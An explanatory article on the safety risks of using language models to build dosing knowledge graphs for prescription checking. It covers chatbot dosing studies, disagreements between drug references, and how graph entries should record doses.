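# Safety risks of using a language model to generate dosing knowledge graphs for prescription checking

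## What a dosing graph is and what it does in prescription checking

A dosing knowledge graph, or dosing graph, is a database that links drugs to the diseases they treat and to the doses that suit particular groups of patients. Prescription-checking software looks up the recommended dose for a patient, compares it with the dose the doctor ordered, and either passes the order or flags it. Human experts have traditionally written the dosing data for this software. Some research groups now generate the data with a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt.

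### What a pharmacist checks, and why doses matter

In most health systems a pharmacist reviews a prescription before the patient gets the drug. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this review the final safeguard against medication errors and divides it into five checks. The pharmacist checks whether the drug treats the patient's diagnosis (the indication), whether the dose is right, and whether the patient has a condition that rules the drug out (a contraindication). The pharmacist also checks whether the patient belongs to a special population that needs more care, such as frail elderly people or people with weak kidneys, and whether the drug could interact with something else the patient takes.

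Governments require much of this checking by law. In China, a 2018 notice from the National Health Commission obliges hospitals to have every prescription approved before they charge for it or dispense it (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2025, *Establishment, maintenance and application effect analysis of the prescription pre-review system*). US federal regulations require a similar screening for prescriptions under the Medicaid insurance programme, and they define an incorrect dose precisely (eCFR, *Prospective drug review*). The pharmacy multiplies the strength of the drug by the quantity dispensed and divides by the number of days the supply should last. For example, twenty-eight 20 mg tablets for 28 days make 20 mg a day. The dose is incorrect if that figure falls outside the daily dosage in "predetermined standards". The check therefore depends on a standard that somebody has already written,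 and a dosing graph is one form that standard can take.

Much of the preventable harm from medication starts with prescribing. *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024), a review for the World Health Organization, pooled 100 studies with 487,162 patients. About one patient in 20 suffered preventable harm from medication, and about a quarter of that harm was severe or potentially life-threatening. Overall, 53% of the preventable harm arose when a clinician ordered or prescribed the drug, and the share was almost 80% in low- and middle-income countries.

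Children are at particular risk. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, combined 61 studies from 29 countries or regions and found that 54% of children in hospital experienced at least one medication error. Based on 35 studies, they estimated that 28% of prescriptions contained an error (95% confidence interval 24% to 31%). Despite the narrow interval, results varied widely between studies. An intensive care unit in Israel reported 1.6% and a group of Italian wards 56%, and Chen and colleagues advise reading the pooled figures as a trend.

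Many of these errors, though not all, concern the dose. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a Saudi study, found that 99 of 145 errors were dose-related.

*Clinical Factors Associated With Patterns of Medication Errors Among Pediatric Hospitalized Patients* counts errors in Ethiopian hospitals at every stage from prescribing to monitoring. The wrong dose was again the most common type, accounting for 77 of 254 errors.

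Many drugs come only in adult strengths, so staff have to calculate a child's dose from body weight and then dilute or divide the product. Because the amounts are small, an error that would hardly matter in an adult can be a large overdose in an infant.

### One drug, from graph to verdict

*Augmented non-hallucinating large language models as medical information curators* (Gilbert, Kather and Hogan, 2024) describes a knowledge graph as a network whose nodes are real-world things and whose edges are the relationships between them. Each edge has a label. For example, an edge labelled "has symptom" might run from the node "COVID-19" to the node "fever".

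A dosing graph works the same way. *Rx Strategist* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows a fragment of one for rosuvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. One node is the drug, another is the disease heterozygous familial hypercholesterolemia (an inherited form of high cholesterol), and a third is the dose, "5-10 mg once daily". An edge labelled "treats" runs from the drug to the disease and carries the age group "pediatric". Another edge, labelled "initial dosage", runs from the disease to the dose and carries the age range, from 8 to under 10 years old, and the oral route.

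Together these pieces make one entry, a complete dosing statement that gives the drug, disease, patient group, route, dose and any conditions. A separate edge leads from the same disease to the starting dose for patients aged 10 to 17.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 20 mg of rosuvastatin once a day, by mouth, to a nine-year-old who has this disease and has not taken the drug before. The software finds the rosuvastatin node and follows the "treats" edge to the child's diagnosis. It then selects the dose edge whose age range includes nine and retrieves 5–10 mg once daily. The software flags the prescription because 20 mg is above that range, whereas it would have passed an order for 5 mg.

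Many systems add a final step in which a language model receives the retrieved dose and the prescription, then writes the verdict and an explanation. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up stored material and giving it to a language model to answer from. It makes the model less likely to invent a dose during the check, but it does not protect against a dose that was already wrong in the graph.

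### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Checking software can approve a dose that should have been stopped (a false approval) or flag a dose that was acceptable (a false alarm). Phan and colleagues regard the false approval as the harmful case because it gives people unfounded confidence in the prescription, whereas a false alarm leads a professional to check it again. But pharmacists who see too many false alarms start to ignore alerts, including the valid ones.

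The counts below are invented, for a system that checks 1,000 doses of which 50 are wrong.

| | Dose should be stopped | Dose is acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 40 | 20 (false alarms) | 60 |
| Software passes it | 10 (false approvals) | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of a system's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the items it should report that it does report. Both depend on what counts as a report, so the same software with the same mistakes can get different scores. In a set of 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of which have a problem, the software might flag 60, including 40 of those 50. If a report means a flagged problem, precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If it means an approval, precision is 930 out of 940, or 99%, and recall is 930 out of 950, or 98%.

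Phan and colleagues count approvals and Zhu and colleagues count problems found, so a false approval lowers precision in the first paper and recall in the second. Counting approvals can also make a useless system look good. With the numbers above, a program that approved every dose without checking it would have 95% precision and 100% recall on approvals, but would catch none of the 50 wrong doses.

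### Why builders turn to language models

The established alternative is a curated drug database, which human experts write and maintain with a great deal of skilled labour. *Development of the Swiss Database for dosing medicinal products in pediatrics* (Tilen, Panis et al., 2021) describes how eight Swiss hospitals each contributed one pharmacist and three senior paediatricians. For every combination of drug, disease and route, a coordinator collected the doses the hospitals already used, reviewed the literature and proposed a dose. Eight paediatricians then had to agree on it. Of 105 proposals, 27 passed in the first round, and most of the rest took two or three rounds.

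The pilot produced 102 recommendations for 30 drugs. By 2021 the database held 448 for 134 drugs, and the team reviews each one at least every four years. Rx Strategist's dataset, by comparison, covers 1,780 active ingredients.

A hospital can buy a database instead, but cheaper databases tend to cover less. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that replaced Medi-Span, a commercial product, with a cheaper one. The new database covered fewer drugs and had no alerts for duplicate drugs or for conflicts between a drug and a disease.

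Hospitals that buy a review system still write rules of their own. Southwest Hospital in Chongqing has a system with more than 2.6 million base rules. According to Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system*, the hospital added 7,043 rules, 3,896 of them on usage and dosage. At the Kunming hospital that Zhou and colleagues studied, pharmacists and engineers created 3,015 rules.

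The pharmacists who could do this work are already busy. Gui and colleagues write that those in large general hospitals can face more than 10,000 prescriptions a day, with about 30 seconds for each. Many countries also have few pharmacists. The International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP) reports an average of 9.55 pharmacists per 10,000 people worldwide, with 12.1 in high-income countries and 3.8 in low-income ones. Vietnam's chamber of commerce and industry, VCCI (2025), reports 3.3 per 10,000 in Vietnam in 2024, up from 2.88 in 2019. The Vietnamese figure counts only university-trained pharmacists, so it is only roughly comparable with FIP's.

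A language model is attractive because it can turn thousands of pages of drug information into graph entries without a committee. Gilbert and colleagues favour building medical graphs this way and call the manual approach laborious and non-scalable.

### Rx Strategist and PharmGraph-Auditor

Rx Strategist, which dates from September 2024, is a prescription-checking system designed for hospitals with too few pharmacists. Researchers at FPT University in Ho Chi Minh City built it with colleagues at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. It reads a photographed prescription, checks each active ingredient against the patient's diagnosis, and then looks up the dose in a graph. A language model generated the graph's dose nodes and relationships.

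PharmGraph-Auditor, from the East China University of Science and Technology in Shanghai, followed in March 2026. It is meant to help hospital pharmacists with the final review and covers all five of the checks described above. Here too, language models extract the facts from drug documents, but the doses go into relational tables (rows and columns), while a graph holds links such as interactions and allergies. Each fact must include the document, section and exact words it came from. When the patient's record lacks something the check needs, such as kidney function, the system is meant to report the gap instead of guessing.

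### Why a stored error is worse than a one-off error

A wrong entry in a dosing graph applies to every patient whose prescription matches it, until somebody finds and corrects it. A language model can also give a wrong answer when someone asks it about a dose, and that person may act on it. But the model generates each reply separately and its replies vary, so other people who ask may or may not get the same wrong answer.

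If the model had stored the rosuvastatin dose for children from 8 to under 10 as 5–20 mg, the nine-year-old's 20 mg order would pass, and so would the same order for every similar child. In a hospital with 10,000 prescriptions a day, an entry that matched only one prescription in a thousand would affect ten a day. Some rules apply much more widely, such as those that staff at the Kunming system call large rules, each of which governs a whole class of drugs.

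A false approval of this kind is also hard to notice, because a stored range that is too high triggers no alert. If the range were too low, doctors would keep getting alerts on correct prescriptions and would probably complain. At the Chongqing hospital, a doctor can sign a prescription directly once the software classifies it as reasonable, and pharmacists manually review the ones it flags. A dosing graph written by a language model could be used at the same step, though that hospital's system is not one.

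People have learned to be wary of a chatbot's answer, but a database row with its units and age range filled in looks the same whether an expert committee or a language model wrote it. Gilbert and colleagues rate the risk of hallucination, meaning the invention of plausible facts, as "high" for a language model alone and "none" for a knowledge graph alone. The rating of "none" is fair for the lookup, which returns only what the graph contains, but not for the contents once a language model has written them. The same article warns that combining the two technologies can still produce important inaccuracies.

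One advantage of storing dosing information in a graph is that a pharmacist can inspect an entry before any patient depends on it, and one correction then applies to every later check that uses the entry. A chatbot generates its answer only when someone asks, so a pharmacist cannot inspect it in advance.

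## Where the doses should come from

A builder can get the doses for a graph in three ways. The language model can generate them using only what it learned in training. It can extract them from a reference text, such as a drug's official label or a national formulary (a handbook of drugs and their doses). Or the builder can license a curated drug database instead of using the model for this step.

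### What speaks for each source

When a language model supplies doses from memory, a pharmacist has no page to check them against, and they are only as recent as the model's training data. Generating doses this way costs almost nothing, and the coverage seems complete because the model will usually give a dose for any drug and any patient, including patients for whom nobody has established one.

When doses are extracted from drug labels, the builder can record the document and sentence behind each entry and rerun the extraction when a label changes. Labels are also easy to get. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes them through a free service called openFDA. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, looked up 574 drugs there and found labels for 472. For China, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Believe in What Medical AI Says?*, collected leaflets for 8,000 drugs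 from a medical website and describe the information as free from copyright issues. The website allows non-commercial citation, so a company selling a checking system would need to review its terms.

Labels are weakest on children. According to *A comparison of the labeling of antineoplastic and supportive medicines*, only 7 of 19 drugs on the World Health Organization's essential list for children had paediatric information in their Chinese, Japanese and US labels.

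Curated databases fill some of that gap, but they can be expensive to license. *Development and Evaluation of a Web-Based Paediatric Drug Information System for Germany* describes a team that built its own prototype, then looked for an existing database to use instead. The team found the licence fees for the British National Formulary (BNF) for Children very high and its references hard to trace. The Swiss database was free but incomplete. The team eventually licensed the Dutch formulary.

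*Evidence-based drug information for children and adolescents in Germany* reports that the German platform, Kinderformularium.DE, now has 637 drug monographs with 5,536 dosing recommendations. It has fewer doses for premature and newborn babies, and more of those are off-label, meaning outside the uses a regulator has approved. A builder should also read the licence, because permission to look up doses on a website may not cover copying them into a graph or sending them to another company's language model.

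### Doses from memory

Wu and colleagues turned their leaflets into 651 multiple-choice questions about dosage and had 13 models answer them without seeing the leaflets. GPT-4o answered 66% correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%. XiaoYi, a medical model from the researchers' own company, scored highest, at 81%. Claude scored 75% on questions about what drugs treat, so it had particular trouble with doses. These are older models, and current ones would probably score higher. But a model that writes a graph entry has no list of options to choose from.

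Many dosing entries also depend on exceptions, such as a lower dose for patients with poor kidney function or a ban on use in patients with a certain disease. Rayeed and colleagues studied one such exception, the contraindication. They found that Wikipedia articles listed 20% of the diseases a drug treats but only 10% of the conditions that rule it out, whereas full FDA labels listed 24% and 23%.

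The models tested showed a similar gap. From the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to the 14-billion one, accuracy on what drugs treat rose from 32% to 50%, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, where guessing would give 20%. All the models were small by current standards, and the link to their training text is only a correlation. Still, the result favours drug labels over a model's memory as a source, provided the builder uses the whole label. The section headed "Contraindications" named under 3% of the conditions, because most appeared under warnings and special populations.

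Two studies from 2026 tested chatbots on doses for patients with poor kidney function. Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so normal doses can build up to a toxic level in these patients.

Between July and September 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses in three difficult cases (*User Beware*, 2026). The patients were a 25-year-old woman with acute kidney injury who had stopped producing urine, and an 11-year-old and a 2-year-old who were both on continuous dialysis. The researchers had agreed on suitable doses from the literature beforehand, and they also compared the answers with Lexicomp, a drug reference that hospitals commonly use. An answer got full credit for the right dose, interval and infusion time, and partial credit if only the daily total matched.

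Six users asked every question. Each user also asked one chatbot the same questions three times, in a fresh browser session each time. The last column below gives the difference between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest.

| Chatbot | Agreement with literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Average variation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94% | 72% | 50% |
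| Copilot | 69% | 69% | 126% |
| Claude | 69% | 28% | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69% | 64% | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 42% | 469% |
| Gemini | 28% | 6% | 248% |

For individual questions the variation ran from 0% to 1,000%, and at 1,000% the highest dose is eleven times the lowest.

One of Claude's answers shows how hard such errors are to spot. For the 10 kg toddler, it recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day, but the literature supports 800–1,200 mg. It then converted this to 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour, which is ten times the correct result. If a graph stored the daily figure, the child would get too little, and if it stored the hourly figure, the child would get about three times the upper limit.

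Citations did not reliably help, since Claude and Gemini each cited some sources that do not exist. OpenEvidence, which specialises in medical literature, performed best and cited real, relevant papers every time, so the results do not reflect memory alone. The study covered only three cases, chosen from an area where experts often give a range, and Hambrick and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

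The patients in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) were more typical. Researchers at Leipzig University took the medication lists of 100 patients leaving a geriatric ward, each on at least five drugs. In October 2024 they asked four chatbots whether any dose needed adjusting for the patient's kidney function. They asked in English and German and repeated the questions eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers. The training data for their version of ChatGPT ended a year earlier.

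A pharmacist scored the answers for completeness, references and correct dosing, among other things. Scores ranged from −19% to 95%, out of a possible 100%. ChatGPT had the highest median score, 76% in English, and Gemini had the lowest, 43% in German. For three of the four chatbots, scores fell as kidney function fell, although the correlations were weak (−0.22 to −0.36). Only eight patients had severely reduced function and none had kidney failure, so the study provides little evidence about the patients at highest risk. Chatbots often lost points for missing references, so a low score does not always mean the dose was wrong.

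The Leipzig researchers call the answers highly reproducible, based on a test of whether average scores had changed after eight days. An average can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse, and two different doses can earn the same score, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict the case series. Hambrick and colleagues compared the doses themselves, which is closer to what matters for a dosing graph.

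A model can also answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 230 questions, five times each, about whether an adult could take more paracetamol or ibuprofen. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent, with 94% of its answers matching its most common answer to the same question, but it was right on only 55% of the questions. Generating an entry several times and keeping the most common version would therefore leave many errors.

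### Calculating a dose and recalling one

Language models have done much better on arithmetic. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?* (2025), 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards answered nine questions on calculating medication for children and averaged 93%. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.0 made no errors, but a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, scored 66%.

A calculation question normally includes the dosing rule. If the rule is 50 mg per kilogram a day in two doses, a child who weighs 18 kg needs 900 mg a day, or 450 mg per dose, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A model that writes a graph entry from memory also has to produce the 50 mg figure. If it writes 90 mg instead, correct arithmetic gives 1,620 mg a day, and checking the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

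GPT-4o did not get a perfect score on a test that required more than arithmetic. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* (Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 60 paediatric cases written for the study, half of which had one error in the dose, the frequency or the choice of drug. The chatbots had to find the errors without a reference text. In English, GPT-4o judged 77% of the cases correctly and missed 8 of the 30 errors. GPT-5 judged 82% correctly and Copilot 87%. When the researchers repeated the English cases two weeks later, each chatbot changed between 10% and 30% of its answers.

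Giving the model the rule helps, but the model still has to apply it. When Kousar and colleagues repeated their questions with a sheet of label rules in the prompt, accuracy rose for all eight models, and GPT-5.6-terra went from 55% to 67%. However, the median change in false approvals was zero, and six models became worse at identifying questions that lacked information needed to answer them.

Models also apply dosing rules to patients the rules do not cover. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) tested 28 models. One rule in the test calls for less tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL a minute. A model recommended the reduction for a patient with only moderate impairment, to whom the rule did not apply. The models' answers often still included a warning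 after a statement that the reason for it was absent. It is safer to store the threshold from the reference text and let ordinary software compare it with the patient's result.

### Reference texts disagree too

On this evidence, a language model's memory is a poor source of doses for a graph. A reference text is better because people can trace each dose back to it and check it, although extraction adds copying errors. But respected references often give different doses, especially for children.

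In *A comparison of five paediatric dosing guidelines for antibiotics*, Mathur, Jackson and colleagues (2020) compared the BNF for Children, the *Blue Book* (a European handbook), the American *Red Book*, a WHO pocket book and India's national guidelines. The recommendations differed for all 32 antibiotics they studied. Their main example is oral amoxicillin for an 18 kg five-year-old who may have mild pneumonia.

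The table below gives the daily dose calculated from each guideline's rule. The last column shows what checking software would do with an order for 1,500 mg a day if it compared only the daily total and allowed no margin.

| Guideline | Rule | Daily dose for this child | Order for 1,500 mg a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNF for Children | 1,500 mg a day for ages 5–11 | 1,500 mg | Pass |
| *Blue Book* | 45–90 mg/kg a day | 810–1,620 mg | Pass |
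| *Red Book*, standard dose | 40–45 mg/kg a day | 720–810 mg | Flag |
| *Red Book*, high dose | 80–90 mg/kg a day | 1,440–1,620 mg | Pass |
| WHO pocket book, pneumonia | 80 mg/kg a day | 1,440 mg | Flag |
| Indian guidelines | 20–50 mg/kg a day | 360–900 mg | Flag |

These editions date from 2013 to 2018, so current ones may differ. The BNF for Children also gave 750 mg a day for ages one to four, so the dose doubled on a child's fifth birthday. Local antibiotic resistance could justify some of the differences between guidelines, but Mathur and colleagues think most of them come from habit and a lack of good evidence.

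Published tables also contain mistakes, and this comparison has one. For 12- to 17-year-olds, it lists 750 mL a day of amoxicillin-clavulanic acid suspension, while the rule for younger children gives about 14 mL a day for a 30 kg child. Somebody probably wrote millilitres instead of milligrams. A model that extracted this line perfectly would put an absurd dose in the graph, supported by an accurate quotation.

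References for newborns vary just as much. *Comparison of antibiotic dosing recommendations for neonatal sepsis from established reference sources* (Liem, Slob and colleagues, 2018) collected 309 doses from eight references. For four of the seven antibiotics, some recommendations differed from the average by more than 50%. The recommended daily dose of meropenem for a baby under a week old weighing up to 2 kg ranged from 20 to 60 mg per kilogram.

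Agreement between references can also mislead, because they copy from each other. Liem and colleagues found that one dosing handbook cited the *Red Book* for five of the antibiotics and that Neofax, another reference, relied on it for two. A builder who takes a majority vote among references may be counting the same opinion several times. *Neonatal Drug Formularies*, a worldwide comparison, found very similar doses for caffeine, morphine and gentamicin, and suggests that the formularies may agree because they all have the same limited data.

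For adults with impaired kidney function, the references disagree even on whether to change the dose. *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations* found a kappa statistic of 0.35 for agreement between four sources, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For neostigmine, a drug that reverses muscle relaxants, one source gave no advice, another gave only "adjust dose in renal impairment", a third gave a precise adjustment, and the fourth required no adjustment.

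Some of the errors counted in the chatbot studies may be doses that another respected reference would accept. The Leipzig researchers, for example, marked answers against product labels and a German database called Dosing. *Kidney function and clinical recommendations of drug dose adjustment in geriatric patients* compared Dosing with four other references on which prescriptions to change, and agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.62.

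Official labels alone are not enough to determine doses. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* found that Polish labels for different products containing quinapril, a blood-pressure drug, gave different dosing schemes for patients with reduced kidney function. Many of the labels it examined also did not name the equation for estimating kidney function, so two hospitals could apply the same threshold differently.

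Labels for new medicines agree more often. *Guidance for pediatric use in prescription information for novel medicinal products* compared EU and US labels and found that the advice for children differed in 61 of 348 indications. The labels rarely contradicted each other. Typically, one gave clear advice and the other stated that safety and efficacy had not been established.

These disagreements are the best reason to pay for a curated database. Tilen and colleagues explain that the Swiss project began partly because off-label doses for children differed so much between handbooks, databases and publications. The project settles these conflicts by consensus, whereas using a model to extract doses from one text leaves them unresolved. Extraction is easier to defend for adult doses that a label states clearly.

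### When a graph mixes its sources

Suppose a builder fills the amoxicillin entry from all five guidelines without recording which guideline each dose came from. If the software merges the doses into one range, it will accept anything from 360 to 1,620 mg a day for the five-year-old. An order for 400 mg a day would pass, although it is less than a third of the WHO dose for pneumonia and only the Indian guidelines allow it. If the graph keeps the doses as separate entries, an order for 1,500 mg a day may pass or fail depending on which entry the software retrieves.

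Guidelines also express doses differently. The *Blue Book* gives the amount for each dose and the number of doses a day, while the *Red Book* gives the daily total. If software reads the *Red Book*'s 90 mg per kilogram as a single dose given twice a day, the child's daily limit becomes 3,240 mg instead of 1,620 mg.

The mistake can be much larger when the units differ. For children with acute leukaemia, Chinese labels give the cytarabine dose by body surface area, while US and Japanese labels give it by weight. A 10 kg child has a surface area of about half a square metre, so mistaking a dose per square metre for a dose per kilogram would multiply the amount given by 20.

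These problems are also hard to fix when the graph's entries don't record their sources. If a doctor disputes an alert, the pharmacist cannot tell whether the model misread one guideline or correctly copied another. When a guideline changes, nobody can find the entries that came from the old edition.

The simplest protection is to choose one main source for each patient group, preferably the one the hospital's doctors already follow, and to store its name and edition with every entry. A second source should be kept separate, with a written rule for resolving conflicts. The Leipzig researchers' rule for marking their chatbots was to prefer the more recent of their two sources and, if that did not settle the question, to turn to clinical guidelines, original publications or the European Medicines Agency.

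## How to record a dose in the graph

A dosing sentence in a reference text usually sets several conditions, such as the disease, the age group, the route and whether the patient is new to the drug. If a graph entry leaves out one of them, it still looks complete, but the software will apply it to patients whom the original rule excluded.

### The fields an entry needs

Each field below prevents a particular mistake.

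| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Drug and salt | A limit of 200 mg for dried ferrous sulfate becomes 200 mg of iron, although a 200 mg tablet contains only about 65 mg of iron |
| Form | A slow-release dose passes for a tablet that releases the drug at once |
| Route | An oral dose passes for an injection, which often has to be smaller |
| Indication | A patient gets a dose that suits a different disease |
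| Age and weight limits | A child gets an adult dose |
| Amount and unit | Micrograms become milligrams, a thousandfold error |
| Per dose or per day | A daily total of 900 mg, taken three times a day, becomes 2,700 mg |
| Interval | A twice-daily dose becomes a once-daily one |
| Maximum | A rule of 90 mg/kg a day allows 5,400 mg for a 60 kg teenager |
| Duration | A one-week course passes as a three-month one |
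| Kidney and liver conditions | A patient who clears the drug slowly gets the full dose |
| Starting or maintenance dose | A new patient starts on a dose that is safe only after a gradual increase |
| Source | Nobody can trace a disputed dose or find the entries that a new edition changes |

Some parts of a dose instruction, such as the interval, need several fields. *Structuration Automatique de la Posologie en Français* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) converts instructions from French prescriptions into structured records, splitting the interval into the number of doses, the length of the period and its unit. "Twice a day" becomes 2, 1 and day, while "every six hours" becomes 1, 6 and hour. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, turned two capsules in the morning and evening into two capsules once a day, which halves the daily dose. Separate fields don't prevent that mistake,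 but they let a reviewer see a 1 where there should be a 2.

A blank kidney field can mean that the reference text requires no adjustment, that it gives no advice, or that the extraction missed a sentence. Using a blank for all three would hide disagreements between references, such as the one on neostigmine. It is safer to record "no adjustment needed", "source gives no advice" and "not yet checked" as different values.

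No fixed list of fields will suit every drug. Zhu and colleagues started with a few fields and had a language model compare them with a sample of drug documents, for example 100 spread across five areas of medicine. The model identified information that had no field, such as infusion rates, and an expert decided what to add. Without supervision, the model tended to propose too many structures, such as separate tables for kidney and liver adjustments, which the expert merged. The process stopped once a run of documents produced no valid proposals.

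### The rosuvastatin entry in Rx Strategist

In the example graph that Phan and colleagues print in an appendix, the dose node for children from 8 to under 10 has too few fields. It puts a lower limit, an upper limit, a unit and an interval into one string, "5-10 mg once daily". Software cannot test whether 20 is greater than a string, so either a program has to split the text into numbers or a language model has to interpret it at each check.

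The age limits are also phrases, such as "children 8 to <10 years of age" on one edge and "children and adolescents 10-17 years of age" on another. A person understands that the second phrase includes someone aged 17 and a half, but a program that stores the upper limit as 17 and calculates age in decimals would exclude that patient. Recording the range as "at least 10 and under 18" avoids the problem.

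A third edge, for adults, applies only if the patient has not responded well enough to 20 mg a day. This condition is stored in the "indication" field, although it is treatment history and not a disease. Phan and colleagues had no detailed patient histories, so they used the starting dose as the baseline and flagged any order that differed from it. An order for an adult whose doctor had rightly raised the dose would therefore trigger an alert.

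The lookup is supposed to account for weight and kidney function, but the example edges have no field for either. They also lack a maximum dose, a duration and a source.

The data behind the graph is also inconsistent. For a child with high blood pressure, the losartan record has a level labelled "Oral", which contains the dosing text. For an adult with the same disease, that level is labelled "Losartan Therapy", and the word "Oral" appears at the start of the text. A program that took the route from the label would record the adult's route as "Losartan Therapy".

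Phan and colleagues also converted micrograms to milligrams automatically. Using a single unit makes doses easier to compare, but each entry should also keep the original wording so that a pharmacist can spot a failed conversion.

### When two drugs share a disease

A more serious weakness is that the dose edge runs from the disease to the dose, while the drug appears only on the separate "treats" edge. This works as long as each drug has its own copy of the disease node.

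Suppose the graph also contains atorvastatin, another statin, and both drugs link to the same node for heterozygous familial hypercholesterolemia. The atorvastatin dose below is invented for the example.

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | treats (pediatric) | The disease |
| Atorvastatin | treats (pediatric) | The disease |
| The disease | initial dosage, 8 to <10 years, oral | 5–10 mg once daily |
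| The disease | initial dosage, 8 to <10 years, oral | 10–20 mg once daily |

A doctor orders 20 mg of rosuvastatin for a nine-year-old. The software goes from rosuvastatin to the disease and finds two doses for that age and route. Neither edge is labeled with the drug its dose is for. If the software picks the second dose, or accepts an order that fits either one, the 20 mg passes. Both stored doses are correct for their own drugs, so a pharmacist who checked them one at a time would find no error.

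The consequences are worse for common diseases, because many unrelated drugs treat them. Rx Strategist's data lists 50 mg as the starting dose of losartan for high blood pressure. One of its sample prescriptions is for 5 mg of amlodipine once a day for a patient with high blood pressure. If the two drugs shared a disease node and somebody typed 50 mg of amlodipine by mistake, the order would match losartan's dose.

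Phan and colleagues do not state whether drugs share disease nodes in their graph. Their construction algorithm processes one drug at a time, so it may create a new disease node for each. Their lookup algorithm takes the drug's name as an input when it searches for doses, but if drugs shared a disease node, the edges in the appendix would not let it filter the doses by drug. Merging nodes with the same name is useful because the merged node shows every drug that treats the disease, so someone could introduce the fault later while tidying the graph.

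Giving each full dosing statement its own node fixes this. The node links to one drug and one disease, and it holds the age limits, route, amount and other fields. The software then searches for statements that link to both rosuvastatin and the child's disease, so it does not return atorvastatin's statement. Storing each statement as a row in an ordinary database table has the same effect. Adding the drug's name to every dose edge would also work, but only if every query checked it.

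In *Exploring the Role of Generative AI in Constructing Knowledge Graphs*, Alharbi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) used a similar design, giving each sentence about a drug's approved use its own node and linking the drug, disease, age group and other parts to it. One node per sentence is too coarse for doses, because a sentence can give one dose for children under 10 and another for older children. Those doses need separate nodes, or the software may pair the younger child with the older child's dose.

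Their experiment also shows why a builder should fix the field names in advance. When GPT-4 chose its own labels, it produced 140 types of context, many of them synonyms. "Medical Treatment" and "Medical_treatment" counted as two types. In a dosing graph, a query for "kidney function" would miss a limit filed under "renal impairment".

### Tables for limits, a graph for links

PharmGraph-Auditor avoids the shared-node problem for doses by keeping them in relational tables, outside the graph. A shared identifier links a drug's rows to its node in the graph.

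Zhu and colleagues base this split on the kind of search each check requires. A dose check is a filter, such as "age over 65, creatinine clearance below 30 and severe liver impairment". A relational database can index ages or clearance values, so the number of steps in a search grows only with the logarithm of the number of rows, reaching about 20 for a million rows. Zhu and colleagues argue that the builder of a graph would have to turn number ranges into nodes or scan every entry.

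An allergy check follows a path in the graph from the drug to its ingredient, then to the ingredient's class, and then to the patient's recorded allergy. Each step takes the same time however large the graph is, whereas a relational database has to search an index at every step.

The reasoning is sound as computer science, but speed matters little at this scale. The 100 documents that a pharmacist annotated for the project produced 2,951 table records, or about 30 each. At that rate, 1,780 active ingredients would need about 53,000 rows, which an ordinary computer can scan in well under a second. Some graph databases can also index numbers. A better argument for tables is that they can enforce strict rules, such as requiring every row to have a minimum age and accepting only numbers in that column. Some graph databases can enforce similar rules, so a builder who already has a graph doesn't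 have to abandon it.

Zhu and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked its step-by-step checking or its stored knowledge, but not with a version that kept everything in one database, so they did not test the split itself. Storing doses in tables did not make them easy to extract. With GPT-4o, 80% of the extracted table records were correct, compared with 96% of the graph records, although this may be because dosing rules are harder to extract than links.

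It is also unclear whether dose limits belong in the table or the graph. One passage puts numerical limits, such as a halved dose below a given kidney function, in table columns. Another describes a general "Constraint node" in the graph for kidney, age and weight restrictions. If the same limit is stored in both places, somebody may update one copy and forget the other.

The graph stores an interaction as a link and a dose as a number in a table, but some prescriptions need both. Zhu and colleagues describe a 59-year-old woman who takes abemaciclib for breast cancer, 150 mg twice a day, and rifampin for tuberculosis. Rifampin speeds up the breakdown of many drugs, and they present her case as one where an interaction calls for a change of dose. A system that checks the link and the number separately could pass the dose as normal and report the interaction without connecting the two. A dosing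 entry therefore needs one more field, for other drugs that change the dose.

### Existing standards for doses and units

A builder can base the fields on FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common format for exchanging health information. HL7, a health data standards organisation, publishes it. The European Medicines Agency chose FHIR for its pilot of electronic product information, so some official drug information may eventually be available in this format.

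HL7's *Dosage* defines the structure for doses in the current release of FHIR. It has separate fields for route, timing, amount per dose and rate per unit of time, and for the maximum dose per administration, per period and per lifetime. This removes much of the ambiguity in a string like "5-10 mg once daily".

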